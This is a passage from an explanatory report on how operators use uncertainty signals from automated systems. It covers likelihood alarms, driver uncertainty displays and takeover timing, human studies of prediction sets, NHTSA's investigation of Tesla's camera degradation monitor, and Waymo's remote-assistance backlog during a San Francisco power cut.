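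With a fixed threshold, the share of alarms that are correct also changes with conditions. In thick cloud, the runway detector might be wrong on one frame in five. If the monitor still flagged 95% of bad frames and 5% of good ones, 83% of its alarms would be correct. A pilot who had learned over many clear days that the warning light is wrong 98% of the time would be ignoring it when most of its warnings were correct.

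## Showing uncertainty to drivers and other operators

A warning light that is either on or off looks the same however likely its alarm is to be true. A pilot could make better use of it if the display also showed that likelihood. Designers who want to show more than "on" and "off" have several choices to make:

- The display can have a few levels or a continuous scale.
- It can be visible all the time or appear only when the operator asks for it.
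- It can give one value for the whole system or one for each function, such as steering and speed control.
- It can sit in the operator's line of sight, glow at the edge of vision, or vibrate through the seat.
- It can give a reason, such as "low sun", or leave the operator to find one.

Extra detail helps only if the operator has attention to spare, and operators often rely on a monitor because they are busy with something else.

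### Alarms graded by probability

In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed *likelihood alarms*, which have several levels of alert, each with a different chance of being true. Many collision warnings also have levels, but they become more insistent as an impact gets closer, not as the evidence for it gets stronger. A likelihood alarm could give a weak alert for an obstacle only a second away if the sensors had barely detected it.

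The runway monitor from the false-alarm examples becomes a likelihood alarm if it uses two of its thresholds at once. For example, an amber light could come on at the threshold that flags 5% of good frames, and a red light could replace it at the threshold that flags 0.05% of them.

| Light | True alerts per hour | False alerts per hour | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Amber | 16 | 1,780 | 0.9% |

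The monitor's score is no better than before, but the pilot now knows which alerts need an immediate response. The amber light would still come on about every two seconds, so it would have to be easy to ignore.

People respond differently to different levels of warning. In a laboratory experiment, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies and repairing containers that failed a quality check. An automatic checker raised alerts for 68 of every 100 containers, and most of these alerts were false. Half of the participants saw every alert as a red alarm. The others had a likelihood alarm, which showed 16 of the alerts as red alarms, 14 of them true, and the other 52 as amber warnings. When participants had no way to verify the alerts, those with a single kind of alarm acted on about two-thirds of them. Those with the likelihood alarm acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of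 the warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions and completed more orders than the single-alarm group.

Some participants in each group could press a button to inspect the container, a simple form of information on demand. Participants with this option made equally few mistakes with either kind of alarm. But those with the single alarm inspected the container after 92% of alerts, while those with the likelihood alarm did so after only 37% of red alerts and again completed more orders.

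A later experiment with 59 people in the same simulated plant suggests that an ordinary alarm with a better threshold can provide much of the benefit of a likelihood alarm. It compared likelihood alarms with two ordinary alarms, one with a low threshold (43% of its alarms were true) and one with a higher threshold (69%). People did best with the higher-threshold alarm. They acted on its alarms so consistently that they missed the fewest faulty containers, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did. A likelihood alarm with three levels of alert also beat the low-threshold alarm, but its 14 users in effect turned it into an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Ten of them ignored nearly all alerts at the lowest level, and at least half acted on nearly all those at the middle level, much as they did at the top one.

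That result may not hold when problems are rare, because 30% of the containers in these experiments were faulty. The runway monitor reaches 50% precision only by missing half of the errors, and even a pilot who obeyed every alarm would get no warning of those. A higher threshold may work better in hospitals, because a patient's condition often worsens gradually and the alarm would then come late rather than not at all.

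Evidence from aviation is mixed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which tested cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, found no benefit from adding warning levels. But the levels depended on how close the aircraft would come to each other, so they may have shown how dangerous an encounter would be more than how likely it was.

### Uncertain cars in the simulator

Most research on showing uncertainty concerns *conditional automation*, in which a car drives itself and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. Drivers in these experiments usually do a distracting task in a simulator, and researchers compare those who can see the car's uncertainty with those who can't.

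Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers travel through simulated snow. Some saw seven bars in the instrument panel that showed how well the car could cope. These drivers looked away from the road for longer than the others, yet took over faster when they had to. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) describes a test of a symbol of an uncertain face that appeared in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol kept a longer *time to collision*, the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changed course or speed. Heesen's *Uncertainty feedback as component in the interaction design for highly automated vehicles* reports a study with 50 drivers, in which uncertainty information gave people a more accurate understanding of the system than conventional alarms did.

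In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues measured the drawbacks as well as the benefits of showing uncertainty. Their 34 drivers searched for targets on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes. One group also saw a stylised heartbeat in the instrument panel, which showed 50 beats per minute in clear air and sped up as fog reduced visibility, reaching 140 in the thickest fog. At the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

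| Average | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first reaction | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

Drivers with the heartbeat took over more smoothly and with more room, and both differences were statistically significant. They apparently reacted little faster, and the difference in reaction time was not significant. They had also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation partway through.

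The drivers without the heartbeat could also see the fog if they looked up, but they reported about the same trust in the car in fog as in clear air. Among drivers with the heartbeat, trust fell as the fog thickened. Psychologists call trust *calibrated* when it matches what a machine can do, a looser meaning than the statistical one.

This may help explain why Beller and colleagues found that showing uncertainty raised trust, while Helldin and colleagues found that it lowered trust. Suppose drivers without a display rate their trust in the car at 60% in all conditions, while those with a display rate it at 80% in clear air and 40% in fog. On a drive that is three-quarters clear, the display raises average trust to 70%. On one that is three-quarters foggy, it lowers average trust to 50%. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of a display's quality, and researchers need to compare trust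 with what the car can do in each condition.

The heartbeat also had drawbacks. Drivers who had it reported more effort and completed fewer search tasks, even when the air was clear and the car's uncertainty was at its lowest. Before the takeover, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. Many disliked having to keep checking it for changes, and Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would do so for long in a car that was driving safely.

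### Displays that need fewer glances

One remedy is a display that people can notice without looking straight at it. Kunze and colleagues had proposed combining lights at the edge of the driver's vision with vibration in the seat. *Enhancing user experience and safety in the context of automated driving* (Kunze, 2019) compared a peripheral display with the heartbeat display in a simulator. Drivers glanced at the peripheral display less and reported less effort, and the benefits for driving and trust remained.

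*Preliminary evaluation of variables* (Kunze and colleagues, 2018) reports laboratory tests in which stronger vibration, or long pulses with short breaks between them, worked well to signal that uncertainty had risen past a threshold. The researchers advise against using vibration to signal that uncertainty has fallen, so a system that warns drivers through a vibrating seat would need a light or sound for that message.

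Vibration can also convey location. Driessen (2019), in *Feeling Uncertain*, tested a belt with 16 small motors on people driving a simulated car by hand. When another vehicle approached from behind on the left, the belt vibrated at the matching point on the driver's waist. If the sensors had detected a vehicle but could not determine its lane, the vibration swept back and forth between the possible directions, giving the driver something like a prediction set. Drivers did better with this uncertain signal than with a belt that stayed still whenever confidence was below a set level. Like that second belt, an alarm threshold discards weak information that a person might have used.

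For displays in the driver's line of sight, colour seems to be the clearest code. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, asked 46 people to sort pictures by urgency. The pictures differed in one of 11 properties, such as size, sharpness or hue, and people sorted hues the most consistently overall. The study used urgency because participants in a pilot study had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. A driver might therefore read a red area over the lane as "danger here" when the designer meant "the car is unsure here".

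These pictures showed separate values for steering and speed control. Separate values may help because people tend to merge their trust in several aids, so one unreliable function can make them stop using others that work well. They may also add to the driver's workload, which Kunze's thesis names as the main concern when a display gives more detail about each function. If a driver must take over the whole car whichever function has a problem, a single value may be enough for that decision, although separate values would show what to look for afterwards.

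A stated reason can also help people choose the right response. Eriksson and colleagues tested visual overlays on the road scene during takeovers. The overlays didn't make drivers react sooner, but a coloured "carpet" on the road or an arrow showing what to do helped them decide correctly whether to brake or change lanes. Like the heartbeat, the overlays improved drivers' actions more than their speed. The overlay's advice has to be right, though, and a monitor that only measures how unusual an image is can't determine whether the driver should brake or steer.

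### When a display replaces looking at the road

Drivers may watch the display instead of the traffic. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, describes a test of this with 48 drivers, half of them novices, in a simulated car that kept its speed and lane. The drivers still had to watch the road and step in when necessary. Skilled drivers do this partly by anticipating what other vehicles will do. For example, if a car merges in front of the vehicle ahead, they expect the vehicle ahead to brake.

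Each driver used one of three displays. The simplest showed only whether the automation was on. Another also showed how well the automation could cope and issued takeover requests. The fullest added information about surrounding traffic. Compared with drivers who had the simplest display, those who saw only capability information and takeover requests anticipated fewer conflicts and paid less attention to clues on the road, while those who also saw traffic information anticipated more conflicts.

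Even so, when drivers had to intervene, those with capability information and requests kept a larger gap to the vehicle ahead than those with the simplest display. They had watched for problems less on their own, but the request compensated for this. This is reliance in Meyer's sense, and it is safe only if the system issues the request. The traffic information may have helped by directing drivers to the source of the problem.

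Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, ran a larger experiment with 215 drivers. During a 14-minute automated drive, everyone watched short documentaries on a transparent screen that seemed to float above the road. One group saw only the videos. A second group also saw wing-shaped bars that grew and turned from green to red as uncertainty rose. For a third group, the words "check environment" replaced the video whenever uncertainty was high. A fourth group had both the bars and the interruptions.

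| Group | Average time looking at the video screen |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s |
| Bars | 512 s |
| Interruptions | 376 s |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 s |

Gerber and colleagues conclude that the bars alone had a negative effect. The gaze times support this only weakly, because the 39-second difference between the bars and the plain video was not statistically significant. The benefit of the interruptions is much clearer. Part of it is automatic, because drivers can't watch a video that has disappeared. But drivers in both groups with interruptions also looked at the screen less even when uncertainty was lower and the video was playing for everyone. They seem to have started checking the road on their own after losing the video several times.

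Seeing Machines, which makes driver-monitoring equipment and employs two of the researchers, summarized the study in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*. According to the summary, the groups remembered the videos about equally well and rated the displays as equally usable. The company also acknowledges that better takeovers have yet to be demonstrated, because the experiment measured where people looked and not how they drove.

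The bars let drivers keep watching, while the interruptions stopped the competing activity. A car can interrupt only the activities it controls, such as a video on its own screen, so a driver reading a paper book needs some other signal.

### How long a takeover takes

Drivers can take control of a car many seconds before they are driving normally. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues studied 20 drivers in a large moving simulator in the United States. The drivers played trivia games on a tablet until the car asked them to take over, usually 10 seconds before a problem such as roadworks and sometimes only 5. They pressed the brake or the control button after 4.1 seconds on average, but their steering stayed unusually variable for up to 30 seconds, and their eyes often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern. The researchers estimate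 that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after they physically take control.

The eye-movement figure probably overstates the delay. The researchers measured the share of time that drivers looked ahead over a moving window of 17 seconds and estimated when it would reach 70%. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who ignored the road completely until takeover, and then looked at it 80% of the time, would need about 15 seconds to reach 70%. The steering results give some independent support for a slow recovery, as does an earlier study that Schwarz and colleagues cite, in which drivers needed about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

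At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 150 metres in the first four seconds and another 540 to 900 metres in the next 15 to 25 seconds. A driver who responded after four seconds would probably still be recovering when the ten seconds allowed under UN Regulation 157 ran out. In another experiment that Schwarz and colleagues cite, drivers given five seconds' notice braked more often than those given seven, and had less time to check their blind spots.

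How much notice a monitor can give depends on the limit that the car is approaching:

- A map can show the end of the motorway minutes ahead.
- Dusk falls slowly, so a monitor that takes two seconds to confirm the change still leaves plenty of time.
- A sudden bank of fog is much harder. To cover both the takeover and the recovery at 130 kilometres per hour, a camera would have to recognise the fog from roughly 700 to 1,000 metres away.

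The main argument for showing uncertainty before a takeover request is that it gives drivers more time to prepare. In the heartbeat experiment, the request came only 7 seconds before the collision point, but the displayed heartbeat had already been at its fastest for 40 seconds. Drivers therefore had time to start watching the road while the car was still in control.

Drivers who get early notice do not always act early, however. Schwarz and colleagues also had the car announce a motorway exit 30 seconds ahead, with a stronger alert after 10 seconds and an urgent one after 20. Some drivers took over about 8 seconds after the first message. The largest group waited an average of 22 seconds, until just after the urgent alert. They had been offered a bonus for a high trivia score, which may have encouraged them to keep playing, but people in real cars will also have reasons to finish what they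 are doing.

### Scripted signals and real detectors

In most of these experiments, no learned component produced the uncertainty. Kunze and colleagues calculated the heartbeat from the visibility in the simulator, and the only takeover came when the heartbeat was at its fastest. Gerber and colleagues had 18 experts watch the recorded drive and rate it continuously with a mouse wheel. Driessen decided in advance where the sensors would be uncertain, and in Schwarz and colleagues' study the car never failed to issue a request. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an accurate display, whereas a real uncertainty score would sometimes be high when nothing was wrong and low when something was.

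As with alarms, most displays of high uncertainty would be needless, because takeovers should be rare. A display that is red for 5% of driving time is red for 300 minutes in every 100 hours, and perhaps only one of those minutes comes just before a takeover. A red bar disrupts the driver less than an alarm does, but drivers might still gradually learn to ignore it, as in the cry-wolf effect. A 20-minute experiment that ends with a takeover can't show whether this happens.

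Showing low uncertainty at the wrong moment may be more dangerous. If the network made an error but reported low uncertainty, the display would stay green. Drivers who relied on the display as He and colleagues' participants did would then be watching the road less when that was their only way to notice the problem. An experiment to measure this risk would need a display that sometimes stays green before a failure, and a comparison group of drivers with no display.

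Some researchers have shown people the output of real perception software, but mostly to study understanding and trust. In one online study, 238 people watched a recorded drive with a prototype's predictions about other road users, so nobody had to take over. In a longer study of a similar display, people had mixed reactions because the software detected pedestrians and predicted their movements inconsistently. Unlike a scripted signal, which changes smoothly, a real one can flicker from frame to frame, and smoothing it would give the driver less warning time.

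*Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction* concludes that most automated driving systems could benefit from displaying reliability information. The simulator results support this for displays that are accurate and easy to understand. For a learned component, designers would first have to show that its uncertainty score rises early enough before real failures, and stays low often enough otherwise, to help drivers.

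## How people use prediction sets

A prediction set can contain several answers, but somebody usually has to act on just one. If a runway detector outputs "runway or taxiway", the pilot still has to decide whether to land. Several research groups have tested how well people choose using these sets, mostly by having members of the public label pictures or short texts.

### Sets against fixed lists

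In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with lists that always gave a model's three most likely answers. They registered their main analysis in advance and randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks, with no help, a list or a set. Some people named objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds. Others identified the emotion in an online comment, or the type of thing that a name in a sentence referred to. The sets and lists contained the correct answer nearly equally often, and participants knew how often.

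This table gives effect sizes, meaning the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants.

| Task | Coverage of sets | Average set size | Lists vs no help | Sets vs no help | Sets vs lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 92% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98% | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All of these differences except the 0.3 were statistically significant. If accuracy is normally distributed, an effect of 0.5 means a randomly chosen person with sets would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person with lists about 64% of the time. Sets did not consistently make people faster.

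People did best when the set contained a single label, which a list of three never does. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers enlarged the sets from 2.5 to 2.8 labels on average, and accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. Accuracy at each set size hardly changed, but there were fewer single-label sets. Much of the benefit therefore came when the model was confident, but operators most need a warning when the model is uncertain.

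The model's top answer was right 67% of the time on emotions, so people would have done better by copying it. The model alone was also more accurate than assisted people on names, but not on objects.

### Blurred and frosted images

These tests used familiar kinds of data. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) added unfamiliar ones. Each of 600 people labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four photographs were ordinary, and twelve had severe artificial blur, snow or frost. People saw either no prediction, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set designed for 95% coverage. The top-one and top-ten displays included softmax probabilities and the sets did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing a set instead of a list.

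The coverage guarantee did not apply to the damaged images, because the calibration images were all undamaged. Coverage still held up fairly well because of how the method scores labels. In simplified form, it adds labels to the set, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities reach a fixed total, such as 0.9. If the model gives one label a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that label. If blur spreads the probability so thinly that the top labels get 0.02 each, the set contains 45 labels. A method that compares each label's own probability with a threshold can instead return an empty set, as happened with the low-contrast photographs in an earlier example.

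Among images that were hard for the model, the median prediction set had 15 labels for undamaged images and between 41 and 63 for damaged ones. The sets contained the true label for 38 of the 40 damaged images, the same as for the 40 undamaged ones. However, the researchers had chosen these images partly by hand, and they report that the sets contained the true label closer to 80% of the time across other selections of damaged images.

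The next table shows estimated accuracy. "Easy" images are those for which the model gave the true label a high probability.

| Images | Average set size | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | – | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 17 | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Damaged, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
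| Damaged, hard, larger sets | 91 | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate with prediction sets than with the other predictions on ordinary images, but more accurate on damaged ones. Judging from the table, difficulty seems to have mattered more than damage. Prediction sets did worst on easy damaged images, where the model's top answer was always right. On hard ordinary images, they had the highest estimated accuracy when the sets were smaller, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Accuracy fell to 52.8% when the sets were larger.

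Sets helped on hard damaged images because they were much more likely to contain the right label. Across the 20 images in the last two rows, the model's top answer was right for one, its top ten answers included the right label for eight, and the set included it for 18. People with sets still chose the right label only about half the time.

In the last row, people did no better with sets than with no help, and much worse with the top-ten list. The list contained the right label for only two of those ten images, so people were probably choosing from it when they should have ignored it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better in such cases. Over the whole experiment, having a display mattered much more than which display it was. Average accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with sets.

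### Requiring a choice from the set

Making people choose from the prediction set is one way to stop them from ignoring good advice. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who labelled noisy pictures of 16 kinds of animal and object. A strict version offered only the labels in the set, while a lenient one added an "Other" option that let people pick any label. If the set was empty, both versions offered all 16 labels.

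People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 85% of the time. At every competitive coverage level, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the prediction set (the strict version) than when they could also choose other answers (the lenient version). In the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer when the set lacked it, but more often they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the strict version, because some of those wrong answers were also in the set, and forcing people to choose from it would not have prevented them. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is better evidence for the strict one.

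A prediction set can lead people to answer wrongly when they would have been right without it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this *counterfactual harm*. They assume that removing wrong labels from a set never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when the person would be right alone and the set lacks the true label. Designers can therefore estimate the harm from the answers of people working alone, before anyone uses the system. But they can't test the assumption directly, because they would need to know what the same person would have answered with a different set. A weaker, testable assumption gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

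To keep average harm below a limit α, designers count the harmful cases k among n calibration cases and accept a threshold only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 120 cases and a limit of 1%, this allows no harmful cases, since even one would give 2/121, or 1.7%. In Straitouri and colleagues' tests, every system that narrowed people's choices caused some harm, and the most accurate ones exceeded the 1% limit. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method that is meant to avoid such harm by building each set from both the person's judgment and the model's.

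Both strict-choice studies assume that conditions stay the same. On badly damaged images, a set may contain only wrong labels, and an operator who had to choose from it would be wrong even if the right answer was obvious. A system that may meet unfamiliar conditions should therefore let its operator reject the set, even if this reduces accuracy somewhat under familiar conditions.

### Unequal benefits

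Average accuracy can also hide differences between kinds of cases. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report preregistered trials in which 600 people identified occupations from photographs or biographies, or emotions from recorded voices. The researchers compared how much prediction sets helped with different groups of people in the data, such as younger and older people in the photographs.

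Some participants got ordinary sets, with 90% coverage overall. Others got sets calibrated separately for each group, so that every group had about 90% coverage. Many researchers regard this as the fairer method. The table compares the groups that benefited most and least. For example, ordinary sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 6% for photographs of people of unknown age, so the gap is 1.34/1.06, or 1.26. A gap of 1 would mean equal benefit.

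| Task | Groups | Gap, ordinary sets | Gap, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations from photographs | Four age categories | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations from biographies | Women and men | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotions from voices | Women and men | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the gap wider in all three tasks. If a model is worse at one group, raising that group's coverage requires adding labels to its sets, which makes them less useful. In the photograph task, calibrating each group separately cut the largest difference in coverage between groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead.

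The gap is the largest benefit divided by the smallest, so it can never be below 1, and chance alone will usually push it above 1. The same increase in three separate tasks is more convincing than any single figure.

The same problem could arise with weather. Calibrating separately for fog would restore coverage in fog by making the prediction sets larger, but the larger sets might not help a pilot make better decisions.

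### From a set to an action

Hullman and colleagues question whether coverage is the right thing to guarantee, because people can't work out how to act from a coverage guarantee. Suppose a pilot is given the set "runway, taxiway", and the loss is 1,000 units for landing on a taxiway, 10 for breaking off the approach and zero for landing on the runway. If the chance that the strip is a taxiway is 0.5%, landing has an expected loss of 5, so the pilot should land. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 50, so the pilot should break off. The set could be the same in both situations. The pilot could choose correctly with a calibrated probability, but 90% coverage doesn't provide a probability for either label in this particular image.

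*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) proves that prediction sets are the optimal way to express uncertainty to a cautious decision-maker, someone who wants the best outcome they can count on with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The best strategy is to find the worst result of each action across the labels in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If landing could bring a loss of 1,000 and breaking off the landing brings a loss of 10, the pilot breaks off. The actual loss can't exceed this worst case when the set contains the true label, so sets with 90% coverage keep the loss within that limit with 90% probability.

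Whether this rule answers Hullman and colleagues depends on what the operator wants. It makes the pilot break off the landing whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%, which someone minimising average loss would not do. It also ignores every possibility outside the set. If the set contains only "runway", a pilot following the rule lands, although up to 10% of all sets may omit the true label and each of those errors could be a disaster. Designers would need coverage far above 90% here, which means larger sets and more abandoned landings. The experiments with people don't test the rule, because they treated every wrong label as equally bad.

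### Evidence from professionals

Most participants in these studies had no special expertise. As Straitouri and colleagues report, a 2021 study found that physicians and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases when they used a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. The study measured the effect of the whole tool, so it doesn't show how much the set format contributed.

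Doctors may also put too much weight on the guarantee. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on a calibration set that is too small, because the usual guarantee holds for a set of any size. With only 19 calibration examples and a 90% target, there is about a 5% chance that the system's actual coverage is below 77%.

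### Set size as a warning

A large prediction set is a reasonable sign that the model finds a case hard, but it doesn't reliably indicate unfamiliar conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, sets averaged 52 labels for one group of ordinary images and 30 for one group of hard, damaged images. An alarm that goes off above 40 labels would tend to flag the ordinary images and miss the damaged ones. On easy images, the median set had only one or two labels even with severe damage, so the alarm would usually stay silent. The model was usually right about these images, so silence is acceptable if the alarm is meant to catch errors, but not if it is meant to detect a change in conditions.

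A large set doesn't reliably show whether the operator can do better than the model, either. In the first Cresswell study, unaided people also did worse on cases with larger sets, so if warnings were based on set size, people would often get the cases they found hardest. Among Zhang and colleagues' hard damaged images, however, unaided people were right 52% of the time on images with larger sets and 24% of the time on those with smaller sets. Each group had only ten images, so this difference may be an accident of selection, but it is a reason not to assume that people and models struggle with the same things in unfamiliar conditions.

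Participants in these experiments also had no option to stop, wait or hand over control, so the results don't show whether people treat a large set as a warning. Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes over 16 images, far longer than a pilot or driver could spend. A list of 91 labels is of little use to an operator who has only a few seconds, and a plain message that the model can't identify the object would probably work better.

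Software could also track the average set size over many images and warn the operator when it rises. It would not need to know the correct answers, but it would still miss conditions that make the model confidently wrong.

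## Two deployed systems: Tesla's visibility warnings and Waymo's requests for help

Two systems in use on American roads have had problems with their warnings. Tesla's driver-assistance software includes a monitor that is meant to alert the driver when the cameras can't get a clear view, but US investigators have found crashes in which the alert came too late or not at all. Waymo's driverless cars can send requests for advice to remote workers, and during a power cut in San Francisco they sent more than the workers could answer in time.

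### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also developed a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor for conditions in which the cameras work badly.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating this monitor in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By the end of the first phase in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before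 impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nobody can calculate the monitor's miss rate from these crashes, because when an alert works, there is usually no crash to report. The investigation therefore mostly covers failures, and probably not all of them. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

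Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because an affected crash might still have happened, and the update presumably would not have changed the other six.

NHTSA opened the next phase, called an Engineering Analysis, on the day it closed the first. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is concerned about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

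### Questions about every link in the chain

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The requests cover the whole sequence of events from the car entering fog to the driver braking.

| Link | What NHTSA wants to know |
|---|---|
| Condition | Which kinds of reduced visibility the system can't recognise, and how long it takes to recognise the others after they come into view |
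| Threshold | The confidence value that triggers each alert, and the true alarms, false alarms and misses of two versions of the detection software |
| Changes to the threshold | What Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking, and whether misses rose as a result |
| Display | The colour, size, loudness and duration of each alert, and whether the driver can dismiss it |
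| Driver | How well drivers understand the system's limits, and how quickly they react |
| Action | How long the driver has between an alert and the system switching itself off, and what the car does at that moment |

Most of these questions imply no finding. For example, NHTSA has not concluded that Tesla accepted more misses to reduce false braking, but the counts it requested would help show whether Tesla did this or built a better detector.

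The requests about timing matter because any delay in recognising the fog or issuing the alert leaves the driver less time to take over. A correct alert can therefore come too late to help, which is why NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect the condition *and* warn the driver appropriately.

One of NHTSA's requests rests on a stated fact, which is that Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. NHTSA has asked why, and what tests Tesla ran on whether drivers would still recognise the need to intervene. Without the chime, a driver looking out of the side window could miss the alert. Yellow also probably seems less urgent than red, since people in Kunze and colleagues' study ranked hues by urgency quite consistently. Tesla may have had a defensible reason for the change, such as complaints about too many alerts. The change can't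 have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened in 2023, and NHTSA hasn't said whether it contributed to any other crash.

The agency also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had posted that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed such statements would have less reason to take over in fog unless the car alerted them. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

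### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's manuals place that responsibility on the driver. They require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive whenever FSD is operating, as Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted in an email to the company. On this view, the alert is extra protection for someone who should already be watching. Drivers do have that duty, but they can see the fog and still not know how well the cameras work in it. In the heartbeat experiment, drivers without a display reported about as much trust in the car in fog as in clear air.

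Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" method, which changes how the software uses the camera signal, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The claim does not cover fog or dust. NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim and for a list of the cars that have the feature.

Musk has defended the removal of radar on safety grounds. In messages to the editor of the news site Electrek, he wrote that cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), he also conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time, which the editor disputes. "Radar Saves Us" is the title of an internal Tesla document that NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the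 limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title that the document shows that radar detects things that cameras miss. That may be right, but the document's contents are not public, and its title is weak evidence of what an engineering analysis found.

Tesla's answers to most of the requests were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on alert thresholds and false braking. As of 5 December 2026, no recall or decision to close the case had become public. The answers may stay confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked that year for confidential treatment of one whole response, so no public version of it exists.

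### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared for smaller outages. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to congestion.

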